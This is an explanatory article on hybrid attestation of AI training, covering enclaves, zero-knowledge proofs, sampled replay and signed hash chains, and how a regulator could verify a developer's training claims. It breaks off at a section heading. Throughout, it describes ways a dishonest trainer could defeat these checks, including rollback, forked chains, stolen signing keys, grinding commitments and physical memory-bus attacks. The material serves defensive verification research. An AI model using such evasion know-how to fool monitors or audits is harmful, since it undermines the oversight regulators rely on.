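# Hybrid attestation of AI training: trusted hardware combined with cryptographic proofs and replay

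## What does a training attestation claim, and what can each method show alone?

A training attestation is evidence about how an AI model was trained, which the developer gives to someone who did not observe the training. Most such evidence is just a statement, and outsiders believe it or not depending on whether they trust the company. Three techniques can provide stronger support for the statement. A processor can sign a record of the software that ran on it, a cryptographic proof can show that a result follows from a stated computation, and an outsider can repeat part of the training to check whether it gives the same result. Hybrid attestation combines two or more of these techniques in the hope that one makes up for the weaknesses of another.

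A developer might give a regulator a language model and state that it was trained on a particular dataset, from particular starting weights, by a particular procedure. Weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. The procedure is the training code and all its settings, including random seeds. The regulator may care because a rule forbids training on some material, such as texts on writing cyber-exploits, or requires other material meant to make the model safer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. The paper assumes that the trainer will lie if it expects to get away with it, which seems the right starting assumption for a regulator.

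The developer is the trainer here, and the regulator is the verifier. The machine operator, which may be a cloud company or the developer itself, runs the computers and has physical access to them. The chip vendor designs the processors and vouches for the secret keys inside them. The operator's identity matters a great deal. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that commercial trusted hardware mostly guards against a host who wants to cut corners, whereas under a treaty the suspected party physically holds the chips.

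### A training run, step by step

At each step the training program takes a batch, which is a small slice of the dataset, runs the model on it and measures the error. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little. A further routine, the optimiser, turns the gradient into an update and applies it. Most optimisers also remember something about past gradients, so they carry a state of their own. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function, which with W for weights, s for optimiser state and d for the batch is

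f(Wᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (Wᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁).

The output of one step is the input of the next, so a run is a chain from the starting weights W₀ to the final weights Wₙ. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small model of 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. The training transcript is the ordered record of the data, settings, seeds and intermediate states, or of short fingerprints of them.

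### Five claims in one sentence

The developer's statement sounds like one claim. It contains five:

1. This code ran, with these settings.
2. It ran on this data.
3. Every step is correct, meaning that each new set of weights follows from the previous one and the declared batch.
4. The record leaves nothing out: no extra data, no extra steps, no earlier round of training.
5. These weights, the ones the regulator holds, are what came out.

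Omission is where a clever liar would probably work, because the other claims can hold while it fails. Suppose the developer declares the finished model itself as the starting weights. The record can then be correct in every line and still hide the whole of the real training. Choi and colleagues use this trick to show that a transcript needs rules about how a run may begin. Their own rule derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that the trainer cannot pick either to suit. (A model that starts from someone else's published weights needs a different check: the regulator compares W₀ with the published file.)

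A trainer can also make subtler false claims. It can join the beginning of one run to the end of another and omit the second run's earlier training data. It can also train on undeclared data alongside the declared data, or skip some of the declared data. Doing both is harder to detect than doing either alone, because the segment then contains the right number of examples and the weights move by a plausible distance.

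A developer can also omit an entire training run, and even a perfect account of one run does not show whether there was another. Gloria Z treats this as a separate requirement, completeness, which calls for a bound on the computing power that no declaration covers. In the post's rough calculation, 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre would pass 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a proposed treaty, in about 100 days. Attesting a run does not help much with bounding undeclared computing power, which takes evidence such as chip inventories and power readings.

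### Integrity and confidentiality

All five claims concern integrity, which means that the computation was the one stated and ran on the inputs stated. Confidentiality concerns who learns the inputs and results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and AI, treats the two as separate properties that different tools provide in different combinations. The regulator wants integrity, but the developer will usually agree to provide it only if its data and weights stay secret, so in practice a scheme needs both.

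With trusted hardware, a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity. A chip's past signed statements remain true if an attacker reads only a customer's data, but an attacker who extracts the chip's signing key can sign anything. Allen and colleagues give the example of ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker extract secrets using only software and then forge attestations.

### Commitments, hash trees and spot checks

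A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. The string can therefore serve as a simple commitment to the file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists two properties that a commitment needs. It must reveal nothing about its content (hiding), and whoever made it must be unable to produce different content that matches it later (binding). A hash alone does not fully hide the file, because anyone who can guess the file can hash the guess and compare, so whoever makes the commitment mixes in a random value before hashing.

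Suppose a run has four steps, with batches A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each batch to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, hashes c and d together to get cd, and then hashes ab and cd together to get r, the root of this hash tree. The regulator receives only r. If it later asks for the third batch, the developer sends C and its random value, along with d and ab. The regulator computes c, then cd, then the root, and checks that the result matches the r it received. If the developer had swapped C for something else, the root would not match. This check needs two helper hashes, and a run with a million batches would need about twenty.

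A spot check uses the same arrangement. After r has arrived, the regulator picks a step at random and examines it closely. The regulator waits for r because a developer who knew the choice in advance could do that step honestly and fake the rest. If one of the four steps is false, checking one step finds it with probability 1/4, and checking two different steps finds it with probability 1/2.

If a fraction p of the steps in a long run are false, m random checks will miss all of them with a probability of about (1 − p)ᵐ. When 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks miss them all about 5% of the time. When only one of 18,000 steps is false, 300 checks find it less than 2% of the time. Spot checks therefore catch large frauds much more reliably than small ones, but some small frauds matter. A modest amount of added data can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger,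 and Choi and colleagues concede that their own methods would miss such additions.

### Enclaves and quotes

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated environment inside a processor. The hardware blocks other software on the machine, including the operator's, from accessing it and lets a remote party identify the code inside. Newer TEEs isolate a whole virtual machine, so ordinary programs can run in them without being rewritten.

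When an enclave launches, the hardware hashes the code and configuration it loads to produce a measurement. For later reports from the enclave, the hardware issues a quote, a signed statement containing the measurement, the platform's security version and a short field filled in by the enclave. The regulator checks the signature against the vendor's collateral, meaning the certificates, revocation lists and version data that show whether the key is genuine and the platform is up to date. It also compares the measurement with the hash of code it has read and approved, and checks that the quote contains a fresh random number it sent beforehand, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new.

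So the inputs are the code and the data, and the output is a signature. The measurement by itself covers only the code. Claims about data and weights have to enter through the field that the enclave fills, and they are worth as much as the code that fills it. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system of this kind on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU: its enclave hashes the dataset as well as measuring the operation, and a quote carries the result. (Tying a quote to a whole transcript takes more bookkeeping.)

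The regulator has to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. That includes how the vendor handles keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports without owning the chip. The launch measurement also doesn't rule out a compromise while the program is running.

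The main limit in the regulator's case is the developer's physical access to the servers. According to Allen and colleagues, current server designs gave up some memory protection for speed, so that identical data encrypts to identical ciphertext, and an attack named TEE.Fail exploits this with a device on the memory bus. A developer that runs its own data centre has enough time to install such a device.

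### Zero-knowledge proofs and zkVMs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a signature. Balan and colleagues give its three standard requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. For training, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines the statement as the claim that a committed model was trained correctly on a committed dataset.

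*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Someone first rewrites the computation as a circuit of arithmetic operations. The prover then takes a public input and a private one, called the witness, and produces a proof that the two together satisfy the circuit. In the running example, the public input would be the procedure and the commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. The witness would be the data and the weights themselves. The regulator sees only the public input and a short proof, which it can check in far less time than the training took.

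A zkVM is a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and outputs a succinct proof (one that is short and quick to check) that the program ran correctly. Developers therefore don't have to build a circuit for each program. Allen and colleagues warn that people often call succinct proofs "zk" even when they hide nothing.

With a cryptographic proof, the regulator doesn't have to trust any chip vendor or operator. It still has to rely on a set of cryptographic assumptions, the correctness of the circuit and the checking software and, for some proof systems, an honest one-time setup. The main limit is the amount of computation the prover must do.

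### Replay

Replay is the least exotic of the three. The regulator takes a checkpoint from the transcript, feeds the declared batches through the declared code and sees whether it arrives at the next checkpoint. The inputs are the transcript and suitable hardware, and the output is a match or a mismatch. (A match has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, unless something removes them.)

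Choi and colleagues reject repeating the whole training run because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds that developers would probably refuse to hand over their data and weights. Rerunning only selected segments solves the cost problem, but the developer still has to share its data and weights. If the regulator runs the replay on its own machines, it doesn't need to trust the vendor or the operator, but the developer must trust the regulator with its most valuable files. That is the main limit of replay, which also leaves the segments between samples unchecked.

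Set against the five claims, the methods compare as follows.

| Claim | Enclave and quote | Zero-knowledge proof | Replay of sampled segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code ran | Yes, if the measurement covers every setting that matters | The result follows from this computation, however the trainer obtained it | The declared code reproduces the sampled results |
| On this data | If the enclave hashes the data as it reads it | Yes, relative to a commitment | Yes, for the samples |
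| Every step is correct | Yes, while the TCB holds | Yes, for every step in the proof | With a probability that depends on the sample |
| Nothing left out | Within the run only | Within the run only | Large omissions within the run, probably; small ones often not |
| These are the weights | If the enclave hashes them into the quote | Yes, relative to a commitment | Yes, by comparison with the last checkpoint |

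No method in the table shows that the dataset is what the developer says it is. A commitment fixes the dataset's bytes, but the developer may have forged the data before committing to it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the committed dataset, and describes this as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. Someone still has to inspect the data. For example, the developer could open the commitment to the regulator.

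### Why combine them

Enclaves add little overhead. Allen and colleagues report under 7% for a confidential GPU running, not training, an 8-billion-parameter model. But relying on an enclave's attestation means trusting the vendor and whoever guards the machine. Proofs don't require that trust, but they are slow to produce. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on a single example, and a real run has thousands of steps with far larger batches.

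Replay can also have low overhead. Liu and Sharma check 1% of updates during training and find that a model of 2 billion parameters takes at most 1.19 times as long to train as normal. But their replays happen on the trainer's own machine, monitored by an obfuscated program that they assume the trainer cannot forge or alter. A regulator might reasonably be unwilling to accept that assumption. An enclave could replace the program, but the regulator would then have to trust a chip vendor.

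## How is a training run turned into a record that an enclave can sign?

The launch measurement in a quote covers only the code that the hardware loaded at launch, but a large training run lasts for weeks. In that time the program reads data that the measurement doesn't cover, crashes and restarts. Outsiders may also be able to reach it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the example of an enclave whose software includes an SSH server, which lets people log in remotely. If no firewall blocks it, an administrator can log in and change the code after the enclave has given out its signed hash. The regulator can guard against this by reading the software and refusing any version that allows this kind of access. But even a program that nobody can alter may train on approved files one day and forbidden files the next, and its launch quote would be the same in both cases.

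### Hashing what goes in and what comes out

The simplest remedy is for the enclave to hash its inputs and outputs as it works and to request a quote when it finishes. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used this method to make "property cards" verifiable. Companies already publish model cards, which describe how they trained a model and how well it performs, and datasheets, which describe the training data. Readers have to take both on trust. In Laminator a Python script inside an Intel enclave does the work and puts a hash of the result in the quote's free field. The cards bind different things:

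- A training card binds the hashes of the dataset, the model's architecture and the training settings to the hash of the finished model.
- An accuracy card binds the hashes of a model and a test set to a score. Cards for fairness and robustness work the same way.
- A dataset card binds a dataset's hash to a property such as its gender ratio.
- An inference card binds one output to the input and the model that produced it.

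If a training card and an accuracy card show the same model hash, a regulator knows that both concern the same file. The script hashes each file while reading it into memory, so the host cannot supply one file for hashing and another for training. The verifier also keeps a list of which measured program may issue which card.

Across models of 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters, hashing and quoting added at most 0.32% to training time. In the longest run, about 59 hours, they added roughly an eighth of a second. These figures compare against training that already runs inside an enclave, so they exclude the enclave's own overhead, and every test used only a CPU. The relative overhead was much larger for single predictions, because a quote took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to load its input and produce an answer. Duddu and colleagues therefore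 suggest creating a signing key at start-up, having the hardware attest it once, and signing each result in software, which took under 5 milliseconds.

A training card covers only the start and end of the run, not the intermediate states, so a regulator who doubts the enclave would have to replay the whole run to check its work by replay.

### The argument against launch-time attestation

In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) call TEEs "the wrong abstraction" for claims about training. They study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central party that merges them. Earlier systems checked each participant's enclave when it connected. Guo and colleagues point out that this check can hardly detect a participant who skips the data-cleaning step in a later round.

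They also object to how much attestation depends on secrecy. On some Intel processors, the attestation key is stored in the memory of a special enclave. Other designs attest a network connection once and then rely on its session key. An operator who reads either key through a side channel, such as a pattern in memory traffic or power use, can forge evidence without altering any computation inside the enclave.

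Their alternative is the exclave, an environment that protects only integrity. The operator may read everything inside it but cannot change anything. The only secret is a signing key, which a separate security processor holds and no software can access. For every task, such as local training or merging updates, the hardware signs a record of the hashes of the inputs, code and outputs. An auditor then matches each record's outputs to the inputs of later records, building a graph from the datasets to the final model. The graph will be missing a connection if someone swaps a file in transit, and will have the wrong shape if someone skips a task.

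Training throughput fell by less than 12% compared with unprotected training, on models of up to 124 million parameters. Checking synthetic records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took about 19 seconds. A true exclave needs a firmware change that only the chip vendor can make, so the prototype uses a software stand-in for the security processor, which gives slightly weaker guarantees. The threat model also excludes physical extraction of keys from the chip, but a regulator may want to cover that attack when the developer has its own data centre.

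The complaint about launch-time quotes seems right, but ordinary enclaves can address it by changing when the hardware signs, as Laminator shows. The complaint about secrecy does apply to Laminator. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked attestation keys would undermine it, and they leave that problem to the platform's maker. An integrity-only design also suits a developer that trains on its own machines, because the developer doesn't need to hide its weights from the machines' operator.

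### Building the chain

A hash chain extends the record from the two ends to every step between them. The procedure has four parts.

1. The enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private half inside. It hashes the public key together with the regulator's fresh random number and puts the result in the quote's free field. Without this link, a developer could present a genuine quote alongside signatures from a key made on a laptop.
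2. The enclave computes an opening value, h₀ = H(N, g, r, q, w₀, u₀). Here H is the hash function, N the regulator's random number, g the hash of the code's settings, r the root of the dataset's hash tree and q a commitment to the random seeds. The last two entries are commitments to the starting weights and the starting optimiser state.
3. After each step, the enclave adds a link: hᵢ₊₁ = H(hᵢ, i, bᵢ, wᵢ₊₁, uᵢ₊₁), where bᵢ is the commitment to the batch and wᵢ₊₁ and uᵢ₊₁ are commitments to the new weights and optimiser state.
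4. At the end, the enclave signs the number of steps n, the last link hₙ, which serves as the root of the whole record, and the final weights' commitment wₙ.

For a run of three steps on batches A, B and C, with commitments a, b and c, the links are:

h₁ = H(h₀, 0, a, w₁, u₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, 1, b, w₂, u₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, 2, c, w₃, u₃)

The enclave signs 3, h₃ and w₃. If the developer later claims that the second batch was something other than B, the claimed batch's commitment will differ from b. That changes h₂ and therefore h₃, so the signature will no longer match. Deleting the second step would also change h₃. The regulator can recompute the chain from the list of commitments. The list takes up about 100 bytes per step, or under 2 megabytes for a run of 18,000 steps. The regulator then checks its weights file against w₃.

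Committing to the weights takes the most time. Guo and colleagues needed 0.69 seconds to hash one gigabyte on a small machine. At that rate, hashing the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model, stored at four bytes each, would take 5.5 seconds per step. Liu and Sharma, whose software keeps a similar signed chain, avoid this by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the product, called a sketch. Many different sets of weights share a sketch, so its hash is a weaker commitment than a hash of the full weights. They argue that any change the sketch misses must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by replaying a step. The alternative is to hash all the weights but add a link to the chain only at checkpoints, or once per block of steps that an enclave replays later.

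The private key from the first part sits in the enclave's memory, and anyone who reads the key can sign an entirely false chain, so the secrecy objection applies here too. The hardware could sign every link instead. Guo and colleagues measured less than 7 milliseconds for a signed report from AMD's security processor, so 18,000 links would add about two minutes to a run of several weeks. On current AMD chips, though, the enclave still needs a secret key to communicate with that processor. Their firmware change would remove the need for that key.

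### Why the commitment comes before the challenge

A regulator who fully trusts the enclave needs to check only the signature, but one who also wants to replay some steps must receive the commitments before anyone can know which steps it will choose. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work between scientists. After each epoch (one pass through the data), the trainer hashes its checkpoints into a tree and posts the root to a public ledger. The verifier then draws segments of the run using randomness that did not exist when the trainer posted the root, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. If 10% of the segments are fake, a verifier who draws 29 has at least a 95% chance of catching the trainer.

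Nguyen and colleagues used only 10 draws in their experiments, on models of at most 500,000 parameters. When a tenth of the training was fabricated, between 31% and 49% of runs went undetected, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. They attribute most of the excess to chance in the draws. When three tenths was fabricated, 2% to 4% of runs went undetected. They did not implement the ledger, and they drew the segments when each run started. This makes no difference against the simple forger they tested, but it would against a forger who watched the draws.

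The randomness also has to come from outside the developer's control. If the rule derived the draws from the developer's own root, the developer could privately change a random value in the commitment, recompute a few hashes, and repeat until the draws missed every fake segment. With 10% of segments fake, 29 draws would miss them all about once in 21 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their own protocol. First, the verifier makes a fixed number of draws to choose which segments to check and reveals them epoch by epoch, so once all the draws have appeared, the trainer can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. Checking each segment independently, with a fixed probability, would keep the trainer from knowing when the checks are over. Second, the protocol doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a trainer could commit to one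 run and submit the model from another. The verifier has to compare the end of each segment with the start of the next, and the end of the last one with the submitted model. A chain with a commitment to the weights in every link makes this comparison easy.

### What a valid chain can hide

**False inputs.** A chain, like any commitment, cannot show that the original data was genuine. The usual remedy is to require evidence from earlier stages and match each stage's output to the next stage's input, as Balan and colleagues propose. For images, that evidence can start with C2PA, an industry standard under which cameras and editing programs sign a record of a file's origin. Cropping a photo invalidates the camera's signature, so the editing program has to sign the new version, and the regulator must then trust that program as well as the camera. For text, Guo and colleagues ran a filter for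 abusive language as an attested task, which added 2% to the training time of their largest model. The auditor can confirm, without reading the data, that the filter processed the committed dataset, but has to trust that the filter identifies abusive language correctly. Laminator accepts certificates from outside bodies that vouch for a dataset, in which case the auditor has to trust the certifier.

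A developer can erase part of the record through rollback, which means restarting the enclave from an old saved state. An enclave loses its memory when it crashes, so it saves its state to disk, encrypted with a key that the hardware derives for that particular code. The developer controls the disk and can return last Tuesday's file instead of today's. The file is genuine, so the enclave accepts it and extends the chain from Tuesday, and the record loses the days since then. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a design for showing how someone wrote a text. The design adds a recovery marker to the chain after each restart, and the verifier lowers its confidence according to the length of the gap. The accompanying proof relies on unforgeable encryption and a collision-free hash, but neither stops a developer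 from returning an old, genuine file. The design's signed checkpoints are more useful here. The enclave makes one every 30 seconds and sends it to the verifier when online, so a verifier that keeps its copies can notice when a chain resumes from an earlier point. Alternatively, a hardware counter that only goes up can number each saved state, and the enclave rejects a file whose number is too low. This works without a network but requires trusting whoever built the counter.

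The developer can also fork the chain by starting two enclaves from the same saved state, feeding approved data to one and exploit texts to the other, and showing the regulator only the first chain. Both chains are valid and the record of the first model is true, but the regulator learns nothing about the second model. Exclave records have the same limit, since Guo and colleagues define each one as proof that at least one such execution took place. Auditors notice a missing record only if the model they are shown depends on it. To prevent forks, the approved code can be written to wait at each checkpoint until a ledger accepts its latest link, and the ledger can be set to accept only one successor to each link. The regulator then relies on the ledger's operators to show everyone the same list, and a ledger outage may halt training.

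**Unrecorded runs.** These rules do not cover a run that the developer never registers. SciCheck deliberately lets scientists run experiments without posting them to its ledger. Finding unregistered runs takes the same outside evidence as setting an upper bound on undeclared computing power, and an independent observer on the data centre's network could add to that evidence. The regulator then has to trust the inspectors who count the machines and the people who maintain the instruments.

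## When does adding a second check remove a trust assumption?

A regulator who doubts a chip vendor can ask for a proof or a replay alongside the enclave's quote. This removes the need to trust the vendor only if the regulator would still reject a false claim even with the vendor's chip compromised. That depends on how the regulator combines the two results and how good each check is.

### Five ways to combine two checks

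| Arrangement | Example | What a forger must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | The regulator accepts a run only with a valid quote and a valid proof | Both checks |
| Either suffices | The regulator accepts a valid quote or a valid proof | Whichever check is weaker |
| Each covers a different part | A quote covers the training, and a certifier vouches for the dataset | The check on the part the forger wants to fake, or the link between the parts |
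| One checks the other's output | An enclave repeats some of a GPU's steps, or the regulator replays some of an enclave's | The checker, unless the false steps escape its sample; also the first method, if its signature is required |
| One carries out the other | An enclave runs the replay for the regulator, or a proof shows that a quote is valid | Whichever method is weaker |

Requiring both checks can only make forgery harder. A regulator may still want to accept either one, even though that can only make forgery easier, because an honest developer whose enclave fails can then submit a proof instead.

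When the checks cover different parts, neither part is safer than it was with one check. A developer with a false dataset has to fool only the certifier. It can also present a genuine certificate for one dataset with a genuine quote for training on another, so the regulator must check that both contain the same commitment. Pass, Shi and Tramèr point out in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that one vendor key serves every application, so an attestation from one application can be meaningful in an unrelated one. In their mathematical model of enclaves, each signature covers a session identifier as well as the program and its output.

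When one method carries out the other, a failure in either invalidates the result. If a forger steals a signing key and uses it to make a false quote, a proof that the quote's signature is valid will be correct, but the quote will still be false. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes another case. Evidence from Microsoft's Azure cloud is too complicated for a blockchain to check directly, so an enclave outside Azure could check it and the blockchain could check that enclave. The blockchain would then depend on both machines. Designers choose such arrangements for other reasons, such as to reduce the computation needed for checking or to keep information secret. For example, an enclave that runs the replay in the regulator's place lets the developer keep its weights from the regulator.

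### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checks independently has a 5% chance of failing, meaning that a forger can get a false claim past it. If the forger must defeat both, it succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If defeating either is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

Now suppose that a single cause, such as a flaw in a shared component, defeats both checks 2% of the time. The rest of the time, each check has its own independent 3% chance of failing. Each check alone still fails about 5% of the time, but the combined figures change:

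Both fail: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² ≈ 2.1%

At least one fails: 1 − 0.98 × 0.97² ≈ 7.8%

The common-mode failure makes forgery about eight times as likely when both checks must pass. When passing either check is enough, it makes forgery slightly less likely, because the failures overlap. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the chance that all three fail would still be just over 2%, compared with 0.0125% for three fully independent checks.

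The percentages describe the regulator's uncertainty about whether the forger has a working attack. A developer with such an attack can use it every time, so a hundred quotes from the same chip are not much better evidence than one.

It is also hard for an outsider to establish that two checks are independent. Two enclaves from one vendor may depend on the same signing system, and even chips from different vendors can share a weakness. An attestation quote and a zero-knowledge proof have much less in common, but both may cover the same training program. If that program has a bug that skips every tenth file, both checks will still pass because the approved program did run.

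### Two rollups with different rules

Blockchains already use enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs together. A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions on its own computers and reports the results to a larger blockchain, such as Ethereum. Ethereum must accept or reject a report before releasing anyone's money.

According to Taiko's *Proving System* documentation, the rollup requires exactly two proofs for every report, and at least one must be a zero-knowledge proof. Two of the four available kinds come from Intel enclaves running different versions of the Ethereum software, and the other two are zero-knowledge proofs from the zkVMs RISC0 and SP1. The enclave is optional because two zkVM proofs satisfy the requirement.

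The rule removes the need to trust Intel, because a forger who can sign anything with Intel's keys still has to break a zkVM. It also removes the need to trust any one zkVM, because a forger who has broken SP1 still needs another proof from RISC0 or an enclave. L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia*, an outside assessment, dates the rule to 3 August 2026. Six weeks earlier, attackers had used an exposed signing key and an incomplete attestation policy to defeat Taiko's enclave-based check, according to the security company BlockSec.

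Requiring two proofs can block honest users. Taiko notes that a broken proof type may be unable to produce a proof for a valid block. If two checks each wrongly rejected 5% of honest claims, independently of each other, requiring both to pass would reject 9.75% of honest claims, while requiring only one to pass would reject 0.25%. Taiko reduces this risk by accepting five pairs of proof types, so any one type can stop working without halting the chain.

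Requiring more proofs does not protect against whoever controls the rule for accepting them. L2BEAT notes that four of the five members of Taiko's Security Council can change the contracts immediately in an emergency. The people who maintain a regulator's checking software would have similar power.

Ethereum accepts a result from Base, a rollup started by the exchange Coinbase, after a waiting period if either an enclave's signature or a zero-knowledge proof supports it. According to Base's *Proof System*, the enclave runs in Amazon's cloud, where it re-executes a range of blocks and signs the result. The wait was seven days when the system launched in May 2026, and Base has since cut it to five. If both proofs support the same result, the wait is one day.

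During the wait, anyone who recomputes the blocks and finds an error can submit a zero-knowledge proof that overrides the enclave. The challenger then collects the deposit behind the false claim. A forger with a stolen enclave key succeeds only if nobody submits a proof in time. This reduces the need to trust Amazon, but users have to trust that at least one competent watcher is checking the blocks. Base runs its own watcher as a backstop.

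Outsiders can recompute Base's blocks because the transactions are public, but they usually could not recompute a suspicious training step because they lack the developer's training data and weights. A regulator that applied Base's rule to a secret training run would have to monitor the run itself or accept the weaker of the two checks.

### Rechecking from inside and outside the enclave

Training often takes place on a GPU that the regulator does not trust, connected to a CPU enclave that it does. The enclave can repeat a sample of the GPU's training steps and sign the record only if the results match. The regulator no longer has to trust the GPU, because tampering with it helps the developer only if the false steps fall outside the enclave's sample. The regulator still has to trust the enclave's vendor as much as before, because a forger with the enclave's signing key could skip both the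 training and the recheck and still sign a statement that everything matched.

A regulator can catch a forger who has stolen the signing key by checking a sample of training steps outside the enclave, either replaying them or demanding a zero-knowledge proof of each. The stolen key doesn't help with those steps, because the regulator isn't relying on the signature there. But the regulator still relies on the signature for every other step, so the check replaces trust in the vendor only to the extent that the sample is likely to include a false step.

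Suppose, again for illustration, that the developer has a 5% chance of being able to forge the enclave's signature, and that the regulator checks 300 of 18,000 steps from outside. As in the earlier spot-check example, a sample that size misses a fraud in 1% of the steps about 5% of the time, which cuts the developer's overall chance of success to about 0.25%. But the sample nearly always misses a single false step, so the overall chance for a fraud that small is about 4.9%. Against small frauds, the regulator is therefore trusting the vendor almost as much as it would without the outside check.

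In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of outside check for inference (using a finished model to produce answers). An enclave on an NVIDIA H100 signs every answer, and about 1% of answers, chosen at random, also need a zero-knowledge proof. They chose this low rate because they estimate that proving one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes hours. They all work at the company DGrid AI, and their performance results come from simulations.

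The 1% rate gives less protection than it suggests. In their algorithm, the draw picks about one batch of answers in a hundred and then a single answer from that batch. One false answer in a batch of 50 would face a proof only once in 5,000 times. Chan and colleagues therefore add a financial penalty: an operator who gets caught loses a deposit. Their condition for deterring a cheat is

(1 − P) × G < P × L,

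where P is the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating and L the deposit. If P is 1%, the deposit has to be more than 99 times the gain. That might be practical for a company selling answers for a few cents each. It seems much less practical for a developer that stands to gain a forbidden model, whose value may be far larger than any deposit the regulator could demand.

### Why extra checkers can help integrity and harm secrecy

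Chan and colleagues also rely on outside watchers, whom they call fishermen, to recompute answers and dispute false ones. They argue that an active fisherman raises the chance of detection close to 1. But their design encrypts each user's question so that only the enclave can read it, which prevents fishermen from recomputing the answer.

The Ritual employee's essay describes the general conflict between verifying results and protecting secrets. Having more operators run the same job makes the result more trustworthy, because a single honest operator can expose a false one. But if the job involves a secret, each added operator could also leak it.

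Suppose three operators each have an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance that all three are dishonest is 0.0125%, but the chance that at least one is dishonest, and could leak the secret, is 14.3%. Getting a false result accepted requires all three to be dishonest only if the regulator rejects any result on which the operators disagree. Under a majority vote, two dishonest operators would be enough, and the chance of that is about 0.7%.

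One remedy is multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which several operators jointly compute on a secret, each holding only a fragment that reveals nothing by itself. According to the essay, this slows the work and adds a lot of network traffic, which would be a serious problem for training.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the conflict in a different way, because only the prover needs the secret. A developer could convince ten regulators without giving its weights to any of them, whereas replay on the regulators' own machines would require ten copies. This advantage shrinks if the developer hires another company to compute the proofs, since that company would need the data and weights too.

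### Enclaves without secrecy

If a check still works when the enclave's contents leak, the developer and the regulator don't have to trust the enclave to keep them secret. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studies an enclave that, like the exclaves of Guo and colleagues, protects integrity but hides nothing about the program from the operator.

If the prover runs a leaky enclave on her own machine, the leak shows her only her own secrets, and the verifier sees only the signed result. The enclave can therefore replace a zero-knowledge proof for a verifier who trusts the chip. Tramer and colleagues used an Intel enclave to build a marketplace for software flaws, in which a seller can prove that she has found a flaw before she reveals it. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) makes the exchange fair. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and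 colleagues, also presents enclaves as an alternative to cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs.

A developer that trains in its own data centre is in the same position as the seller. If the developer rents the machines instead, the leak reaches the cloud company, and the argument no longer works.

Pass and colleagues define a "transparent" enclave as one that reveals the program's entire internal state to the attacker but keeps the hardware's master signing key secret. They conclude that chip designers would need to protect only the attestation algorithm from side channels, and could treat every customer's program as visible to attackers. This is a much smaller task, but the regulator still has to trust the vendor to have done it properly.

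The regulator could guard against a stolen key by requiring a second check that doesn't depend on the key. If the second check is a zero-knowledge proof that the developer computes itself, the developer doesn't have to share its weights with anyone.

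## Can an enclave police an untrusted GPU by rechecking random steps?

Many GPUs that developers still use for training, such as NVIDIA's A100, have no enclave of their own. A developer could train inside a CPU enclave instead, but CPUs are much slower at this work. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, proposed a compromise in which the GPU does the heavy computation and a CPU enclave repeats a random sample of it. (TrustFL, a system from the same year, used sampled checks in federated learning.)

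Their attacker is a cloud operator who controls the GPU, the memory and all the software outside the enclave, and who wants to plant a backdoor in a customer's model. The customer is honest and supplies clean data. In the regulator's case, the developer both supplies the data and controls the GPU, so someone has to inspect the dataset separately, but the rest of the design still applies.

### How the enclave and the GPU divide the work

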